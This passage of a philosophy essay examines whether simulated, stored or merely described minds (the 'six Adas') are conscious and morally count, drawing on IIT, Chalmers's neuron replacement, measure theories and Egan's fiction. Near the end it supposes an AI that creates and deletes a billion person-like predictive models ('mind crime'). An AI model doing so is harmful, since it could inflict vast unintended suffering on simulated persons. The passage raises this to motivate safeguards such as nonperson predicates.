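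Lerchner also argues that a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, and never because something hurts. But an ion channel in one of Ada's neurons also opens because of a voltage. Lerchner can say that Ada's pain is the physical activity of her living brain, so it causes whatever that activity causes. A functionalist can say the same about the computer's activity. To choose between them, we need a theory of which physical activities are experiences, and Lerchner hoped to avoid relying on a theory of consciousness.

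### From maps to metabolism

In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) defended Lerchner against philosophers who treat computation as a property of physical mechanisms. They argue that if a brain and a chip carry out the same computation, the computation can't be identical to either, so it must be an abstract type that both belong to, and someone then has to decide which systems belong to that type.

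This argument seems to prove too much, because it would also apply to hearts. Ada's heart and a dog's heart belong to an abstract type, and a biologist decides what counts as a member, but each heart still pumps blood. A functionalist thinks that having a headache is like pumping, in that each member of the type does it for itself.

Bishop and Nasuto also think a computer lacks a stake in what happens to it. In their view, a living cell has such a stake because it continually rebuilds the parts that keep it going, and hunger and pain matter to an animal because it could die. Engineers assemble a robot from outside, and nothing that happens to it matters to it in this way. Lerchner, like Bishop and Nasuto, leaves room for conscious machines with the right physical make-up. The neuroscientist Anil Seth takes a similar position in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*.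 He ties consciousness to life but considers artificial consciousness more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

Bishop and Nasuto's most striking evidence comes from a robot that Nasuto and colleagues connected to a culture of living rat neurons. The neurons received signals from the robot's sensors and sent commands back, but the system showed no sign of understanding or independent agency. Bishop and Nasuto infer that living tissue isn't enough without the metabolism of a whole organism. But a functionalist would predict the same result, because a small culture of neurons also lacks the organisation of a rat's brain.

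The link between metabolism and pain more plausibly explains why pain evolved than what pain is. Animals that minded being injured probably survived longer, but it doesn't follow that an individual headache needs a body at risk. Ada's headache doesn't seem to get worse when her life is in more danger.

### Replacing Ada's neurons

Functionalists also have a positive argument, which Chalmers developed in the 1990s. In it, surgeons replace Ada's neurons one at a time with silicon chips. Each chip responds to signals from its neighbours exactly as the old neuron would have. At a thousand neurons a second, the operation takes about 2.7 years. Ada talks and acts normally throughout, because her muscles get the same signals as before.

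At the end she has no neurons left. If she has no experiences either, they must have stopped suddenly or faded. A sudden stop would mean that replacing a single neuron out of 86 billion made the difference between a headache and nothing. If her experiences faded, at some point she had a very slight headache while sincerely calling it a splitting one. She would be thinking clearly and yet be badly wrong about what she was feeling. Chalmers finds both possibilities implausible and concludes that the headache would probably stay as it was.

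In a second version, the surgeons leave one of Ada's neural circuits in place and add a silicon copy, with a switch between the two. If the copy produced a different experience, flipping the switch back and forth would make a tomato look red, then blue, then red again. Ada would not notice the change, since both circuits send the same signals to the rest of her brain.

Her failure to notice is an assumption of the story, as it was when Durham's Copy counted to ten. So the argument relies on the premise that someone thinking clearly can't be so wrong about a present experience. People with Anton's syndrome are blind and insist they can see, but they have brain damage, whereas nothing is wrong with Ada's reasoning. The premise is attractive, but anyone who thinks experience depends on living cells has a reason to doubt it. Ada's judgements about her headache depend on signals between neurons,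 which the chips preserve whether or not they preserve the pain.

Critics of functionalism have answered in different ways. Searle imagined a patient who goes blind during such an operation and is horrified to hear their own voice say that they can see. But the operation leaves the signals in the patient's brain unchanged, so nothing in those signals would correspond to the horrified thought. Lerchner says that the loss of experience is not mysterious, because experience requires metabolism, and replacing a neuron with a chip that copies only its electrical signals removes that metabolism. That may explain why Ada's experience would end, but not what she would feel halfway through.

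Someone who thinks brain rhythms matter can challenge the thought experiment. Neurons release chemicals and produce electric fields as well as firing, and if these affect their neighbours, a chip that only passes on signals will change how the rest of the brain behaves. To avoid this, the chips would have to reproduce the chemicals and fields too. The better they did so, the more they would resemble neurons, and the less we could learn about ordinary computers from the thought experiment.

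IIT is compatible with Chalmers's conclusion, because chips connected like neurons may keep the same causal structure. The surgeons could then move from the chips to an ordinary computer by having one processor do the work of two chips, then of four, and so on. After 37 doublings, a single processor would do the work of all 86 billion chips. Ada would still complain of a headache, but according to IIT her experience would have disappeared at some point during these steps.

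Defenders of IIT have less trouble with a sudden change than other critics, because their formula can have a sharp threshold. Tononi and Koch predict that if surgeons gradually weakened the 200 million fibres between the halves of a brain, one mind would suddenly become two. A small change could similarly end the merged Ada's experience. This makes the sudden loss less arbitrary, though Ada would still be wrong about her headache from then on.

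### The right organisation in the wrong form

The merged processor is a good test for functionalists too. Shiller is sympathetic to the view that organisation matters, and agrees that a computer might have the right organisation for consciousness. But Shiller thinks it might have it in the wrong way, because the parts that play the important roles may need some integrity of their own.

Suppose a single processor updates a billion neurons a second, and has to update every neuron in Ada's brain a thousand times to simulate one second of her morning. Simulating that second takes about 24 hours. Each neuron is a number in memory that stays unchanged for 86 seconds between updates, and each update takes a billionth of a second. The numbers never affect one another directly, because the processor has to fetch each one and write back the result. The computer might also keep moving the numbers from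 place to place, as happens with virtual memory.

If Ada's headache needs billions of lasting parts that act on one another, this computer may not provide them, even though it responds correctly to every input. Shiller concludes that present computer designs aren't suitable for building unambiguously conscious systems. Engineers could avoid the problem with a different design, such as one with a separate circuit for each neuron.

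It is hard to say how much integrity a part needs. A part can't be required to keep the same matter, since neurons continually replace their molecules. We also don't need an integrity condition to exclude rocks, because a rock already fails to respond as Ada would. Someone who adds the condition has to explain why a headache should depend on whether one circuit does many jobs in turn. Shiller's position is therefore mainly a reason to doubt that ordinary computers could be conscious.

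### What this means for the six Adas

Here is whether each form of Ada has a headache on the main views:

| Form of Ada | IIT | Living processes or electrical rhythms | Organisation, with limits on how a system carries it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Running program | Probably not on an ordinary computer; possibly on chips connected like neurons | No, unless the hardware has the right physical process | Depends on the hardware |
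| Disk in the drawer | No | No | No |
| Log | No | No | No |
| Book, while someone works through it | No | No | Unclear |
| Function | No | No | No |

The book is an odd case because a living brain helps run it. But the reader's metabolism and brain rhythms support the reader's experiences, not Ada's. IIT gives a similar answer, since the reader's brain is far more integrated than the reader and the book together, and exclusion allows only one of these overlapping systems to be conscious. For Kanai and Ma, and for Shiller, the answer largely depends on whether pencil marks that affect one another only through a reader's hand count as parts of a single system.

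Most of these views require Ada to be running as well as made of the right material, but IIT doesn't require activity. According to the theory, a brain in working order could have an experience while its neurons were nearly silent, because experience depends on how the neurons could affect one another. IIT therefore gives a reason to question the assumption, made in the paper on copied brains, that a brain with no activity has no consciousness. A supporter of IIT can deny that the running program has a headache and still allow that a silent brain, going through no steps, has some experience.

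## Do described minds count morally?

Suppose a novelist with unlimited patience writes a log of every state of Ada's brain, in order, during a morning when someone tortures her. If a log can be in pain, the novelist has done something terrible, even if nobody ever reads it. Imagining the same morning in enough detail might be just as bad. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay *Nonperson Predicates* mentions the standard advice that authors should be cruel to their characters, and isn't sure that the simulation in an author's head falls short of being a person. It almost certainly does, since no author can keep track of 86 billion neurons, but that reason doesn't apply to a log that records every brain state.

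But describing minds seems too easy to be a serious moral wrong. Anyone who has Ada's rule $f$ can write "$f$, from every possible starting state", which covers every tortured Ada and every blissful one. If describing a mind created its feelings, writing that phrase would cause more misery than all of human history has, and a great deal of joy. Aguirre's djinn faced the same problem when it accidentally imagined a starting state that led to bliss.

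### Two defences of the novelist

The novelist could say that descriptions have no experiences. Or the novelist could say that the tortured Ada exists as a mathematical structure whether or not anyone writes about her, so the log adds nothing. Either defence would work for the novelist, but the two have very different implications for someone who runs the torture on a computer.

If descriptions have no experiences and running programs do, whoever runs a program that simulates a mind in pain causes that pain. Writing the program is harmless unless it leads someone to run it.

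This leaves open whether a mind could matter without feeling anything. The forum post *can you have an egoistic preference about your own birth* describes a mind that is stored on a disk but never run, and discusses whether its preferences about the outside world have moral weight. If such a mind's wish for one more flower in the world counts, anyone could create a billion reasons to plant flowers by writing a billion disks, which seems absurd. People who think that satisfying preferences is what matters could avoid this by counting only minds that have already run, which would still let them respect the wishes of a patient under anaesthesia.

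The second defence would also excuse a torturer, because if the tortured Ada exists anyway, running her adds nothing. *Caring about possible people in far Worlds* sets out how this leads to paralysis. If all possible people matter, and nobody can affect which people are possible, then nobody can affect what matters. A second argument concerns the risk of human extinction. If we have nearly as much reason to worry about merely possible worlds where disaster strikes as about actual ones, and there are infinitely more merely possible ones, nothing we do here noticeably changes the total.

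Readers have asked Egan why the characters in *Permutation City* care about their goals if every version of events happens anyway. He answers that some people would become passive and others wouldn't, and that he chose the more interesting story. This is a good answer about fiction, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to keep trying.

If all structures count equally, choosing well doesn't change the total, because another structure contains someone almost identical who chose badly. This holds even if choosing well improves the chooser's own structure, which includes their choices. People who believe that all structures are real therefore need measure to say that running the torture is wrong. On their view, running it gives more measure to pain that exists anyway.

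Under UDASSA the increase is enormous, because a program that finds Ada on a computer in our universe is far shorter than one that lists her state directly. So even if the tortured Ada would exist without being run, nearly all of her measure could come from the computer that runs her.

| View | Writing the log | Running the torture |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions have no experiences, but running minds do | Harmless in itself | Creates the pain |
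| All structures are real and count equally | Changes nothing | Changes nothing |
| All structures are real but have different measures | Bad if logs add measure | Raises the measure of the pain |

The original puzzle returns in the third row because Finney's version of UDASSA gives measure to records. Printing a million copies of the log could therefore be about as bad as running the torture many times. Someone who accepts measure but wants to clear the novelist of wrongdoing has to choose a version that requires causes, such as Christiano's.

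### One victim or a thousand

Measure can also conflict with a simple count of victims. Suppose 1,001 computers are each about to torture a copy of Ada for an hour, and an engineer has time to disable either the first computer or all the others. The first stores her without encryption, while each of the others encrypts her with its own 20-bit key. If a key adds 20 bits to the program that locates her, each encrypted copy has about a millionth of the unencrypted copy's measure.

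| | Disable the first computer | Disable the other 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Adas spared | 1 | 1,000 |
| Measure of each | 1 | 0.000001 |
| Hours of torture prevented, weighted by measure | 1 | 0.001 |

The engineer should spare the thousand if we count each Ada equally, but sparing the single Ada is about a thousand times better if we weight them by measure. With 10-bit keys, weighting by measure would make the two options almost equal, so the right choice would depend on the length of a key that no Ada can detect.

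A defender can say that measure is a more general way of counting, not a property of the pain, and that anyone who thinks numbers matter already multiplies the badness of a pain by how many people have it. Counting by measure is sensible where there is no ordinary count, but here there is one, and the measure gives a different result.

The defender can also appeal to what the Adas want. Suppose each knows the set-up but not which computer she is on. If she should expect experiences in proportion to their measure, she is 99.9% sure that she is on the first computer, so she asks the engineer to disable it. All 1,001 Adas make this request, and if the engineer grants it, 1,000 of them are tortured. This is the same problem as in Carlsmith's numbered rooms, with much more at stake. It suggests that a weight based on program length is a poor guide to whom we should help, at least when we can count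 the victims.

### Dividing concern between branches

Quantum branches are different because they may be impossible to count. Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, points out that splitting is only approximately defined, so there is no exact number of branches.

Greaves argues that people in a branching world don't need to be uncertain about anything. Suppose Ada is about to make the measurement in which "up" has a weight of 0.36 and "down" has 0.64. She knows that one later Ada will see "up" and another will see "down", and there is no further fact about which of them will be her. Both will have a headache, and she can set a machine to dispense an aspirin after only one of the results. Greaves thinks she should care about her future branches in proportion to their squared amplitudes, so she should set the machine to dispense it after "down".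 The 0.64 is how much she cares about the branch where a later Ada gets the aspirin, not the chance that she will get it, which is why philosophers call such weights a caring measure.

This way of understanding the weights weakens Deutsch and Wallace's argument for the Born rule. They assume that how a device measures a particle makes no difference, as long as it measures the same property of the same state and gives the same rewards. That seems reasonable if Ada is merely unsure of the result. But if she is dividing her concern among later people, she might care about the device's design, for instance because she thinks one design leaves more of them with an aspirin. Greaves accepts that the assumption is hard to justify without uncertainty, and proposes that we treat acting in line with the Born rule as a basic principle of rationality. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, Price (2008)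 objects to both Greaves's version of the argument and Deutsch and Wallace's.

Even so, there is an exact rule for how much to care about each quantum branch, and physicists use the same rule to predict experiments. We have no comparable rule for other mathematical worlds.

### Caring about simple worlds

In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai leans towards the view that all possible worlds are real and that probabilities represent how much a person cares about each. Any choice of these weights looks arbitrary, but perhaps people are allowed to have arbitrary values. Dai admits that this view adds another hard problem about values.

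The idea fits well with Dai's updateless decision theory. Let $c(w)$ be the weight of world $w$ and $U(w, \pi)$ the value of what happens there under policy $\pi$. The agent chooses the policy with the highest total

$$\sum_w c(w)\, U(w, \pi).$$

Only the product of $c$ and $U$ affects Ada's choice, so nobody could tell from her behaviour whether she thinks one world twice as likely as another or cares about it twice as much.

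A commenter on Dai's post asks why anyone would then settle for the weights that science uses, when it would be more pleasant to care only about worlds where everything goes well. Dai asks in reply whether you would put all your money into lottery tickets if someone gave you a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real. If not, Dai suggests, you may already care more about simple worlds. But most people would refuse because they expect to lose, and Dai's theory is supposed to replace that expectation with caring. Their refusal doesn't show whether they are acting on what they expect or on how much they care about each world.

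Scott Garrabrant develops the view in a dialogue called "Preferences without Existence" (2014). One speaker describes creatures that have evolved in a simulated Game of Life, and the second hopes they will survive. When the first speaker reports that the simulation has stopped, the second keeps hoping, because the hope was about what follows from a simple set of rules. The hope becomes much weaker when the first speaker says that the rules actually take millions of bits to describe.

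Garrabrant believes that all mathematical worlds exist and that none exists more than another. He regards weighting them by simplicity as a preference. Someone with this preference prepares for a kettle to stay on the stove because worlds where it floats away are complicated and matter less to them. They act exactly like someone who thinks those worlds are improbable.

Benya (2014), in *I like simplicity, but not THAT much*, tests Garrabrant's theory by imagining that a voice tells everyone on Earth they live in a mathematical multiverse without any measure. If it takes 100 extra bits to describe a world where this happens, Garrabrant's weights make that world about $10^{30}$ times less important than the same world without the voice. Someone could plan to act as though some things really exist more than others until they hear such a voice, and to follow Garrabrant's theory only afterwards.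 By Garrabrant's weights this plan is silly, because it applies the theory only in worlds that hardly count. Benya thinks it is a rather good plan, and concludes that one strange event doesn't make a world matter that much less.

Other people may not share Benya's intuition, but it shows how extreme the weights are. Preferring simple worlds is quite natural, but halving one's concern for the people in a world for each extra bit in its description is much less so.

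### Does Ada's pain depend on who is watching?

If measure is only a matter of preference, a tortured Ada in a complicated world seems to count for less because an onlooker prefers short programs. How much her suffering matters shouldn't depend on that preference.

Part of this objection is easy to answer, because the weights don't affect whether Ada is in pain or how much it hurts. They describe how someone weighs her pain against other things, and a selfish person's indifference to strangers doesn't make the strangers suffer less.

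Garrabrant gives a more ambitious answer in the discussion below Benya's post. A commenter had objected that anyone can rescue any theory by choosing suitable values. Someone who believes a teapot orbits between Mars and Jupiter could say that, in a big enough universe, some copies of them live near such a teapot, and only those copies matter. Garrabrant concedes that there is no objective difference between the two cases, but compares the greater importance of simple worlds to the wrongness of killing. Killing is bad from Garrabrant's point of view, and it would still be bad if Garrabrant changed their mind.

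This avoids making Ada's importance depend on a passing opinion, but the comparison with killing isn't very close. We can say what killing does to its victim. But in Garrabrant's dialogue, the reason for caring more about simple worlds is that they are more beautiful, which has nothing to do with the person in pain.

Garrabrant also denies that the weights are unfair. With infinitely many worlds, "count them all equally" has no clear meaning until we choose a way to count. One way is to treat each world as a program on an endless tape of bits and give all tapes equal weight. A world whose description is 20 bits shorter then gets about a million times as many tapes. Counted this way, everyone matters equally, and simple worlds come up more often. But a different universal machine would read the same tapes as different worlds, so someone still has to choose the machine, and that choice affects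 which worlds get more tapes.

Some choice of this kind is hard to avoid if the population is infinite. If infinitely many people are in pain and infinitely many are happy, curing one headache leaves both totals infinite. Suppose we number the people and give them weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. Curing the third person's headache now improves the total by 1/8. But curing the first person's headache is better than curing the headaches of any finite number of other people, because their weights add up to less than 1/2. The weights make the totals finite by counting nearly everyone for almost nothing, and who counts for so little depends on how we number the people.

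### Predictions that are people

The difference between describing a mind and running one could matter in practice if machines learn to predict people very accurately. Yudkowsky compares this with astronomy, where astronomers had to calculate Uranus's position moment by moment to notice the discrepancy that led them to Neptune. Similarly, the most accurate way to predict a person may be to run a simulation detailed enough to be a person. If asked who it was, such a model of Yudkowsky would say that it was Eliezer Yudkowsky and that it seemed to have experiences, for much the same reasons as he does.

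An AI might also test a huge number of models and delete each one that made a wrong prediction. If it tried a million models for each of a thousand people, it could create and kill a billion people without anyone intending it. The victims wouldn't need to be exact copies of anyone. Bostrom calls harm that an AI does within its own thinking "mind crime".

Yudkowsky's proposed safeguard is a nonperson predicate, a test $N$ that gives every program $p$ a 0 or a 1 and satisfies

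$$N(p) = 0 \implies p \text{ is not a person}.$$

The test must never give a 0, which clears a program to run, to a person, but it may give a 1 to a weather model. A test that always gives a 1 would be safe but useless, because the AI could never run anything. A test that clears only programs with less than a kilobyte of memory would probably be safe too, but it wouldn't clear any useful model of a human. Engineers could combine several tests and run a program if any of them gave it a 0. Yudkowsky said he had only trivial tests.

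Yudkowsky says it would be very convenient if a model left out enough detail to avoid being conscious, but nobody knows whether it would. When a commenter asks why the AI couldn't solve the problem itself, he answers that it would have to understand consciousness without simulating anything conscious along the way.

Another commenter suggests that the AI could still consider the hypothesis that a person works in a certain way by studying the abstract properties of a model without running it. If experience needs a chain of causes, this is promising, though the AI would have to make sure that its analysis didn't go through the same steps as the model. If integrated information theory is right, predictions on ordinary computers probably don't have human-like experiences anyway. And if every structure has its experiences whether or not anyone runs it, and all count equally, the AI does no harm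 even by running the models. That implication is a good reason to be suspicious of the view.

### Breeding minds

Some people might create such minds deliberately. In Egan's *Permutation City*, characters start a simulated universe in which intelligent life evolves from microbes. Egan's biggest regret about the novel is that he treated this idea uncritically. He came to think that anyone who did it would be "utterly morally bankrupt", because billions of sentient creatures would struggle and die along the way. Our own ancestors went through the same thing, but he doesn't think this gives us the right to inflict it on others.

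Egan does not object to evolving simple programs for specialised tasks. He worries about people who might try to evolve artificial intelligence by breeding, testing and killing millions of sentient programs. If the process took a thousand generations of a million programs each, and every program suffered for one minute, the total would be a billion minutes of suffering, or about 1,900 years.

Even for someone who accepts the dust theory, the claim that these creatures suffer somewhere in the dust anyway is a weak excuse for running them. If running them adds nothing to suffering that already exists, we have no moral reason to run them or to refrain, but if it does create suffering, we have a strong reason to refrain. So someone 99% sure of the dust theory would still have to weigh an expected 19 years of suffering against whatever they hoped to learn.
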